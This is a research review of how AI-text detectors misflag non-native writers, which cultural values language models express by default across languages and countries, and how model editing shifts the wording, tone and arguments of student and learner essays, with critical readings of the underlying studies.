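Even a detector that treats everyone's unaided English alike will flag non-native writers more often if they polish their writing with language models more. Whether this is unfair depends on what an institution infers from a flag. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* describes a case in which the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Courts face a similar problem because a detector's error rate depends on who wrote the text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros,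 2025) explains that American federal judges consider a technique's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence.

Removing detectors would not end false suspicions. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had flagged as AI-written. In about a third of the cases where an officer thought an essay was more likely AI-written than human, GPTZero had not flagged it. Officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for essay quality and whether GPTZero had flagged the essay.

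### The same text before and after a human editor

Park and colleagues compared two versions of the same documents instead of comparing groups of writers. They obtained 135,389 documents from Wordvice, a company that sells English editing. For each document, they had the version a non-native writer submitted between 2018 and 2025 and the version a native-speaking editor returned. About 53% were academic manuscripts, and 38% were admissions documents. Wordvice's policy allows editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but prohibits AI rewriting. Gahye Jeong, one of the three authors, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited texts.

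Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors without adapting them to these documents. On texts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The table shows rates for nine of the detectors in that period.

| Detector | Family | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
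| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | Classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |

Park and colleagues' two sets of rates for these years don't always agree. In the other set, RADAR flagged 88.3% of the unedited texts and MAGE flagged 16.7%.

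A better reason to distrust the highest rates is how the study defined a flag. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as a flag. For the detector based on log-probability, their formula places 0.5 at an average log-probability of −5. Assuming natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of *e*⁵, or about 148, and any text with a lower perplexity is flagged. The unedited texts' average score of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 20, well below that threshold. Native speakers' academic prose would very likely be flagged too, but the study has no native-written control group, so it can't show that any of the 13 detectors treats non-native writers worse than native ones.

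The rate for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector is also puzzling. Chambers and Kelley used the same cutoff of 0.5, and the detector flagged 1.7% of the Reddit posts they tested. Reddit posts are very different from manuscripts, but the gap is so wide that the two teams may have run the detector differently.

The comparison between versions is much stronger evidence. Editing raised the share of flagged texts by 5.4 percentage points for Fast-DetectGPT and 6.9 for LastDE+, but lowered it by 13.0 points for MAGE and 5.6 for RADAR. Heavier editing tended to produce larger shifts. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts, and the effect of editing was large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

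Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes a text more predictable, which would raise scores based on word probabilities. This makes sense, since an editor who corrects "she have" replaces an improbable word with a probable one. Trained classifiers may instead have learned to associate polished prose with human authors. These are only correlations, but they show that "bias against non-native writers" is too simple a description, because detectors differ in whether they respond to the errors in a learner's English or to its correctness.

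Texts from after ChatGPT's release support the same conclusion. MAGE flagged 10.1% of the unedited documents from 2023 to 2025, less than half the earlier rate. If clients had started writing with language models, a working detector should have flagged more. Perhaps clients had started polishing their drafts with models, and the polish made MAGE more likely to classify the drafts as human. The mix of documents may also have changed.

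### False positives in research on values

None of these studies measured values, but their error rates matter to anyone who does. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI-written essays express different values from human ones, and sorts the essays with a detector. Let π be the true share of AI-written essays, *s* the share of these that the detector flags (its sensitivity) and *f* the false positive rate. The share of all essays that the detector flags is then

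*q* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

If 20% of the essays are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, it correctly flags 18% of all essays. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the human-written essays, that adds 0.8%, for a total of 18.8%. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, that adds 16%, for a total of 34%, and nearly half of the flagged essays are by humans.

These mistakes can hide a difference in values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-written essays average 6 on a ten-point scale from duty to personal choice, and human ones average 4. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, the flagged essays score about 1.9 points higher on average than the rest, close to the true difference of 2. If it wrongly flags 20%, the gap shrinks to 1 point.

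They can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose nobody used AI, and half the writers are native speakers with an average score of 6 and half are non-native speakers with an average of 4. If the detector flags 1% of the native writers and 20% of the non-native ones, then 20 of every 21 flagged essays come from non-native writers. The flagged essays average 4.1 and the rest 5.1. The researcher would conclude that AI pushes writing towards duty, but the gap exists only because the detector flagged mostly non-native writers.

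If the error rates are known, solving the equation for π gives a more general version of the correction applied earlier to biomedical papers:

π = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

When 34% are flagged, this gives (34 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 20%, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

The formula assumes that the researcher measured *s* and *f* on the same kind of writers and texts as those being studied. Someone who applied the native writers' false positive rate of 1% to the non-native essays would get (34 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 37%, almost double the true share. Researchers usually measure *f* on texts from before ChatGPT and *s* on texts they generated themselves, so changes in human style or in the models people use can distort the result, as they can with estimates from word frequencies. The formula also treats every text as either human-written or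 AI-written, but a polished draft is a mix of both.

Sensitivity must also be well above the false positive rate. If a detector flags 95% of AI texts and 93% of human ones, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated share by 50 points. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports a similar problem with RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT. In tests on mixtures of human and AI sentences from scientific papers, the share they flagged stayed almost constant, however many of the sentences were AI-written.

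Some differences are too large for false positives to explain. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' data, compared with 38.6% of the domestic applicants. If both groups had used AI equally often, GPTZero must have wrongly flagged about half of the international applicants who hadn't used it. Before ChatGPT, the share of all applicants it flagged never exceeded 1.4%, so the international applicants almost certainly used AI more.

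Correctly estimating the share of AI-written essays doesn't correct the labels on individual essays. A researcher who knows that 20% of the essays are AI-written, and that nearly half of the flagged ones are not, still doesn't know which essays to leave out of the comparison. Researchers avoid this problem when they run the texts through a model themselves, because they know which version the model produced.

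## Which values language models express by default

Language models tend to answer survey questions like people in a few rich countries, even when the models were developed in China or answer in languages other than English. These answers suggest how a writing tool might change the values in a text. But surveys measure the model default, which is what a model writes when nobody has given it an opinion, while a text submitted for editing already contains the writer's opinion.

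### Putting survey questions to a model

Researchers usually measure a model's values with the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, politics and social norms in more than 120 countries. In one group of questions, respondents rate actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Researchers ask a model the same questions, usually several times because its answers vary, and compare the results with those of national populations.

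Many differences in values between countries fall along two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values (*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, 2026). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared the values expressed by five popular models with those of national populations and found them closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers often call such societies WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

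National averages hide a lot of disagreement, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with social groups across Europe as well as with whole countries.

### One model in many languages

Most of the early evidence came from questions in English. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 of the "justifiable" questions in the languages that each country's survey respondents had used. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries.

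They also measured the distance between countries as the square root of the average squared difference between their answers. In an invented example, people in one country rate divorce 8 and abortion 7, while people in another rate them 2 and 3. The differences are 6 and 4, so the distance is √((36 + 16)/2), or about 5.1. If the model answers 8 and 7 in the first country's language and 7 and 6 in the second's, the distance between its two sets of answers is only 1.

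Vicario and colleagues found this kind of shrinkage mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Most of the shrinkage came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model's answers stayed near the WEIRD range in every language. The paper contradicts itself about the direction. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but answers near the WEIRD range should be more permissive, because people in WEIRD countries accept these behaviours more.

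On other questions, the model's answers did not resemble those of WEIRD populations. They condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging more harshly than people do almost anywhere. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it varied widely between languages and were often near the middle of the scale. The result on political violence comes from one question, and the study tested only one small model.

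### Naming a country works better than using its language

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. All the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. Their answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's values than asking in the country's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. A preprint appeared in November 2025, so the models tested all predate 2026.

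In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. They used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. For each question, they calculated the gap between the model's answer and the population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked whether changing the prompt reduced it.

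Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking models questions in the local language changed their answers but didn't bring them closer to the population's. The average gap between the model's answers and the population's rose from 0.337 to 0.341 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.309 to 0.319 for Claude. Adding "I am from" and the country's name reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only 0.007 and Claude's by 0.018. Asking the models to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced GPT-5.4's gap by 0.073 and Claude's by 0.019, with the greatest improvement on religion.

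Some of the gap between a model's answer and a population's answers comes from the model giving a single answer, rather than from bias. If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer has a gap of 0.5, so changes in the gap between prompts are more informative than its size.

GPT-5.4 can evidently predict some national differences that its ordinary answers don't reflect. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models often give English-centric responses in other languages but more local ones if the prompt states the cultural context. This means that a non-native writer probably won't change the default much by writing the request in their first language or by mentioning where they are from.

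Models that are more fluent in a language don't necessarily match its speakers' values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared three families of models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched the survey data more closely as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models did not do so consistently.

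### Models built in China

If a model's values came mainly from its developer's country, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They used 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable various actions are, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values such as loyalty, equality and purity. Because some people and models rate everything highly, they rescaled each set of answers to compare only which items were rated relatively high or low.

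All 20 models answered World Values Survey questions more like American respondents than Chinese ones. Their similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly.

The moral questionnaire is a less reliable guide, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned even further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey comparison leaves out five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they never answered some of the questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

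Models built for a particular language don't clearly do better than general ones. Wedgwood and colleagues tested small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. But the local models were much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how well a local model as large as those two would do.

### Stance in texts about American and Chinese politics

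Survey questions force a model to pick a number or an option, which is unlike most writing. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, instead asked models to write letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 requests, which combined the 60 issues with 100 request templates, three framings of each issue and two languages.

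A language model labelled each text by its stance on the issue. Lim and Röttger chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for this after comparing six models' labels with human labels on 500 texts. It scored 0.81 for agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect.

The table shows the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against, calculated from their results.

| Model | Chinese issues, in English | Chinese issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
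|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

Language made a large difference on Chinese issues. In English, even the two Chinese models wrote more texts against than in favour. A student in Beijing who wants a sympathetic essay on Chinese politics may find that using English instead of Chinese affects the result more than choosing DeepSeek over ChatGPT.

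A model's origin matters more on American issues, where the Chinese models were more critical in both languages. Across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger found that language had a somewhat larger effect than origin (0.066 versus 0.056, on a measure that is 0 when two sets of stances are identical). They can't say why origin matters, since models from different countries also differ in training data and many other ways.

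The negative scores may reflect the choice of issues rather than hostility to a country. The Chinese issues include cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which few people anywhere would defend. The American issues include closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text that favours those ties is not pro-American. Comparing columns is safer because the issues are the same in both languages.

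These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, since a model's judgments about divorce can resemble an American's even when its position on Taiwan is Chinese. Between 43% and 67% of each model's texts were neutral in every column, which fits Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's finding that models are neutral on most topics.

### GPT-3's "American accent"

In all these studies, the model had no text to preserve. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, gave GPT-3 existing texts to summarize and checked whether the summaries kept the texts' values. They ran the tests in 2021 on an early version without instruction training. The seven researchers picked texts from countries and languages they knew, mostly ones whose values differed from mainstream American values. They ran each English text six times and texts in other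 languages more often, then discussed the outputs as a group.

| Text | Value in the original | An output that changed it | Outputs that kept the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | Public safety comes before gun ownership | A warning about "the end of the right to self-defense" | 4 of 6 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men's wish to dominate women | A claim that women are attracted to dangerous men | 3 of 9 |
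| Angela Merkel's speech on refugees, 2015 | A moral and constitutional duty to help | A call to limit immigration | 6 of 20 |
| French government text on secularism | Secularism unites citizens and protects freedom | Secularism as a reaction to "the rise of Islamism" | 1 of 12 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | Equal rights to decide on having children | A complaint that the UN's opinions about women "are all bad" | 7 of 8 |

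The best evidence of a specifically American influence is one of the six outputs in the firearms case. It included a call for Australians to contact their representatives and have them vote against the bill, although the input text described principles already in force. Johnson and colleagues note that 69.5% of Americans in the World Values Survey preferred freedom to security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. Four of the other five outputs were reasonably faithful, and in the fifth the Greens party was blamed.

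When asked for a summary of the de Beauvoir passage suitable for a male pupil, GPT-3 produced a French output that copied the text almost word for word but added a negation. De Beauvoir describes an ideal woman who freely submits to a man's domination, and in the output she does not. A reader could easily miss this change. The version for a female pupil had no such error, but a single pair of outputs can't show that gender was the cause.

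Other cases are harder to interpret. The reported counts for Merkel's speech (6 faithful, 10 changed and 5 nonsensical or irrelevant) add up to 21 rather than 20. Johnson and colleagues link the call for limits to American debates, but many Germans also wanted limits in 2015. GPT-3 garbled a Lithuanian president's speech about the Soviet occupation, but its Lithuanian was so poor that the errors may not be evidence about its values.

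They found that texts many countries wrote together kept their values better, and suggest that carefully negotiated language leaves less to reinterpret. Their examples make this less convincing. One output they counted as faithful to the UN convention declares abortion a human right, a claim that does not appear in the excerpt. A UNESCO excerpt demands that AI developers reduce environmental damage, but several outputs praise AI as a tool against climate change instead.

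These results also apply less to current tools because GPT-3, unlike modern assistants, was not trained to follow instructions. Half of the standard prompts for English texts ended in "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which often introduces a summary online. A model that only continues text may instead produce anything that could plausibly follow a gun law on the internet, including an angry comment. The study also tested summaries, which have to leave things out, whereas polishing can keep every point. Johnson and colleagues treat the study as a historical baseline. It can't be repeated because that version of GPT-3 no longer exists.

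It shows that a model can reverse the values of a text it was supposed to preserve. But the texts were mostly by well-known Western authors and institutions, and none was an English draft by a non-native writer.

### From a default to a change in someone's text

A simple model helps to separate what these studies measured from what they didn't. Suppose a text scores *v* on some value, the model's default is *m*, and an edit moves the text a fraction *k* of the way towards the default:

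*v′* = *v* + *k*(*m* − *v*)

If *m* is 8 on a ten-point scale of accepting divorce and *k* is 0.1, texts by a group of writers who average 7.5 will shift by 0.05 points, while texts by a group who average 3 will shift by 0.5 points. The same tool could therefore barely change the values Dutch writers express but noticeably change those Jordanian writers express, even though it treats their texts the same way. It would also homogenize the texts, shrinking differences between writers by 10%.

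The survey studies estimate *m* but not *k*, which could be close to zero when a model only corrects grammar. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* warns against generalizing from survey answers to other uses. Estimating *k* requires a paired design that compares people's own drafts with the model's versions of them.

There is also no single default *m*. Calling the default "Western" hides large differences between Western countries, as the Australian and American answers about freedom show. It also leaves out Japan, one of the four countries whose values were favoured by the models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study. The default also depends on the model. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that expressed values differed more between sizes of the same model than between different models. A writer who switches from a large model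 to a smaller version of it may therefore get a different default.

On many topics, language models' default position is close to neutral. If a tool pulled supporters' and opponents' texts equally far towards the middle, it would cause no net value drift, but each writer would publish a milder opinion than they started with.

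## What changes when a model polishes a finished text

A language model usually changes little when it corrects only a text's grammar, but when it has to improve or rewrite the text, it replaces much of the wording and sometimes alters the argument. Most experiments that compare texts before and after editing measured style. None of those described here scored the values in non-native writers' drafts before and after polishing, so they can't provide a value for *k*, the fraction of the distance to the model's default that an edit moves a text.

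### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues used students' opinion pieces for a local newspaper, which argued for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on the content and wording of each draft, and the student then revised it. This happened in 2021, so the revisions show what people did without ChatGPT. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts to three smaller models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, with and without the expert's comments.

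The models received one of five instructions: revise the essay in general, make "minimal" edits, revise for grammar, finish the essay as if the draft were only its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe their "minimal" instruction as a request for necessary corrections only, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length of the essay but not the number of changes. The 31% to 56% fall in pronouns they found under "minimal" edits is therefore an effect of rewriting. Of the five instructions, only the one about grammar resembles light polishing.

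### How far the essays moved

Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the essays using an embedding model, which turns each essay into a list of hundreds of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the essays differ most, and the first two become the axes of the map. The shift is how far an essay moves between the draft and the revision.

The table shows the shifts for two of the models with an embedding model called MiniLM.

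| Instruction | Expert's comments included | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length ("minimal") | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length ("minimal") | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand on the ideas | Yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Without the comments, rewriting moved the essays about five to nine times as far as grammar correction did. Gemini moved them almost as far when it had to keep their length as when it had to expand them.

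Grammar correction shifted the text much more when the model also received the expert's comments. Measured with a second embedding model, the comments raised the shift from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. Abdulhai and colleagues' main claim about grammar, that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, refers to the version with comments. A model that receives "revise for grammar" together with a remark that the second argument needs evidence has conflicting instructions, and it may reasonably follow both.

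Style alone could explain why the models' revisions move essays in the same direction. If a model makes every essay more formal, an essay for self-driving cars and an essay against them could move the same way without a change in either essay's stance.

Other researchers have used the same kind of measure to argue that rewriting preserves meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, three models from early 2026 rewrote 300 personal stories. The originals and rewrites had an average MiniLM similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also reports high similarity across several models, prompts and kinds of text.

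These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues. Cosine similarity, the measure in both of these studies, depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If both lists have length 1, a similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.90), or about 0.45, so the same two texts can seem close on one scale and far apart on the other. Whether a change seems large also depends on the comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the students' own, which changed the text less, while *Voice Under Revision* compares rewrites with unrelated texts, which differ far more.

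Neither comparison can show that the polished text kept the original's conclusion. A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may represent them as similar.

### Vocabulary and tone

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much the vocabulary changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* is a word's share of the draft, *q* its share of the revision and *m* the average of the two, then

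divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose a revision replaces a fifth of a draft with words that appear nowhere else in it, and the old words disappear completely. The words that stay have *p* = *q* = *m* and add nothing. For the words that change, *p*/*m* or *q*/*m* is 2, whose logarithm is 1, so each sum is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.2.

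The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the expert's comments, claude-haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and the three models' "minimal" revisions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. The charts label these averages as distances, which often means the square root of the divergence, so they are safer to read as a ranking than as shares of replaced words. Even so, the models changed the vocabulary a great deal when asked for minimal revisions.

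The grammar of the essays changed too. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' versions also scored as more analytical in software that sorts vocabulary into psychological categories. A writer who argued from experience may end up with an argument from general principles.

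For emotional tone, Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a standard list that links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The models raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' revisions changed each category by less than 5%. (Abdulhai and colleagues' introduction describes the increase as roughly a doubling, which these figures don't support.)

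Word counts are a poor guide to which position an essay supports. "Self-driving cars prevent deadly crashes" contains two negative-sounding words but supports self-driving cars. Some of the increase in emotional words also comes from cutting other words. If 6 of a text's 100 words are emotional and an editor removes 10 pronouns and articles, the emotional share rises by 11%, to 6 in 90, although no emotional word has been added. The increases that Abdulhai and colleagues report are too large to come from such cuts alone. But a rise in both positive and negative words looks more like generally stronger language than a shift towards one opinion.

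### When the argument changes

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. In the most striking example, a student concludes that America is "perhaps" not ready for the cars yet, because their "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The sentence contains no grammatical error. Claude-haiku, which was supposed to revise for grammar, kept the conclusion that America is not ready but reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

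The edit swapped the two sides of the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America must first be able to introduce the cars efficiently to "truly reap their advantages". The student doubted that the cars were worth having, but the revision presents their advantages as given and leaves only the question of when to introduce them. Someone sorting the two versions by stance might still label both "against".

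This looks like a mistake, since an editor who wanted to favour the cars would be unlikely to leave the conclusion in place. It would be evidence of drift only if the models made similar changes in the same direction across many essays. Abdulhai and colleagues believe that they did, moving the essays towards support for self-driving cars, but a count of stances before and after editing would be much better evidence than the map.

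In another example, the revision kept the student's stance but changed the framing. The student lists four objections to self-driving cars, including lost profits in other industries, and then supports the cars. After a general revision by gpt-5-mini, the paragraph still supports them, but it reduces the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The student had presented the question as one on which reasonable people disagree, and the revision makes it sound nearly settled.

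The best example for comparing instructions is a student's essay about self-driving cars. It begins with a car accident that friends of the student's roommate had on their way to a birthday celebration. The student weighs the arguments, says they are wary of the cars and wouldn't buy one, and ends with the individual's responsibility to make informed decisions when driving.

Gpt-5-mini's grammar edit kept the wariness and the appeal to individual responsibility. Its general revision kept the wariness too, but added support for "continued development and careful integration" of the technology and a list of duties for regulators and manufacturers. It also attributed the accident partly to impaired judgment, although the student hadn't said what caused it. In the expanded version, the student remembers how ordinary "that trip" felt, with everyone laughing and in a rush, even though the student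 wasn't in the car in the original.

The student's own revision moved in the opposite direction. It clearly opposed making self-driving cars popular, added an argument about lost jobs, and ended by saying that people should not rely on others, or on vehicles, to make decisions for them. In this essay, the human revision changed the stance more than the model's grammar edit did. This change is not objectionable, because the writer chose to make it. A large change is therefore not always a distortion, and a small movement on the map does not guarantee that the opinion stayed the same.

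Even the grammar edit changed one evaluation. The student had called the use of computers to drive cars "a salient decision", and gpt-5-mini changed this to "a promising solution". "Salient" means noticeable, which does not quite fit here, so the student may have meant that the idea was sensible, obvious or merely prominent. An editor who replaces a misused word has to guess what the writer meant, and the guess may be more favourable than the original thought. This could affect non-native writers more than others, because a model has to guess more often when a text contains more misused words.

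### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use gpt-4o-mini and 45 to a control group that could not use any model. They then divided the group with access into 28 light users, who had used the model for information or advice or not at all, and 27 heavy users, who had generated at least about 40% of their text with it.

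Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so it could be a rise from 20% to 34% or from 40% to 68%. If the reported significance test labelled each essay only as neutral or not neutral, its result implies that very roughly 40% of the control essays and 70% of the heavy users' essays were neutral.

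The experiment does not show that the model caused this difference. Access was random, but participants who had it chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money, or little interest in the task, may have been more likely to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but would dilute any effect of heavy use.

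Users also requested some of the neutrality. In a conversation published by Abdulhai and colleagues, one heavy user told the model to write an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs, but that money alone can't bring true happiness. Value drift includes only changes the writer didn't ask for, so this neutrality doesn't count. But the model had just offered ten ideas for the essay, many of which described both the benefits and the limits of money, so it may have influenced the request.

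The results are also uncertain because the judge was a model from the same company as the one that helped write the essays, and it may assess neutrality differently than a human reader would.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native speakers in the United States so that country and first language wouldn't affect the results, and they say the findings may differ for other people. Heavy use could have a different cause among non-native writers. A native speaker who lets a model write most of an essay may not care about the topic, while a non-native writer may care deeply and need help only with the English. Such a writer might insist on a clear position, or might have more trouble noticing that it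 had become vague. The experiment can't show which is more common. Heavy users also used the model for much more than polishing a finished text.

### Over-correction in learners' English

Researchers who build grammar correctors have long studied needless edits, which they call over-correction. They distinguish minimal edits, which fix only clear errors, from fluency edits, which also make a text sound more natural. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that standard tests based on learners' texts penalize a wrong change more than a missed error.

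*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of editing on 450 essays by English learners with nine first languages. Experts had already corrected the essays with minimal edits. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini correct the grammar with no limit on its changes, and separately had it rewrite the essays while preserving their meaning and tone. They also used a system trained to make minimal edits.

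Word error rate measures how far a text is from the experts' version. It is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to match that version, divided by the version's length. The rate was 13.0% for the learners' uncorrected drafts and 9.7% for the specially trained system. It was 26.3% for gpt-4o-mini's grammar corrections, which left the essays about twice as far from the experts' versions as the drafts had been, and 54.2% for the rewrites.

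The extra edits can change what a sentence means, as they did with one by a Hindi speaker. The learner wrote that every English learner "searches the way how to learn english", and the expert changed this to "searches for the way to learn English". Gpt-4o-mini corrected it to "searches for ways to learn English", which turns the one right way into several. In its rewrite, the learner "seeks ways to improve their skills", which keeps the topic but makes learning a language a kind of self-improvement.

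Uluslu and colleagues also scored how close the corrections and rewrites were in meaning to the experts' versions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the corrections scored 0.924 and the rewrites 0.847. As with embeddings, such scores can't rule out small changes in the values a text expresses. The researchers wanted to find out whether software could still detect a writer's first language after editing, so they did not measure values or stance.

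Polishing also changes academic English in a consistent way. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o used longer words and simpler sentences, and the same effect appeared with DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and with different prompts. Abstracts by native speakers changed in the same direction as those by Chinese authors, but the differences between the two groups largely persisted. If values changed in the same way, a study that looked only for homogenization would miss the change.

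### What narrower instructions achieve

Models from 2026 still over-correct when they receive a plain request. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested several, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,384 sentences, mostly from learners' essays. They compared each model's edits with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match the annotators' edits, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the model also made. The usual overall score gives precision more weight:

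F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

When asked to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 51.1%. When Karpo and Chernodub told it to make minimal edits and not to rewrite or paraphrase, precision rose to 70.2% and recall fell to 30.7%, while the overall score hardly changed, from 56.2 to 55.8. For every 100 corrections the annotators made, the model made 51 matching edits and about 38 others with the first prompt, and 31 matching edits and about 13 others with the second.

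Some of the other edits were justified, because an error often has more than one good correction. The narrow instruction removed about two-thirds of the other edits, but it also removed two-fifths of the matching ones. A native speaker who makes few errors therefore loses few corrections by asking for minimal edits, while a non-native writer who makes many may have to choose between a text that still contains mistakes and one that contains changes they didn't want.

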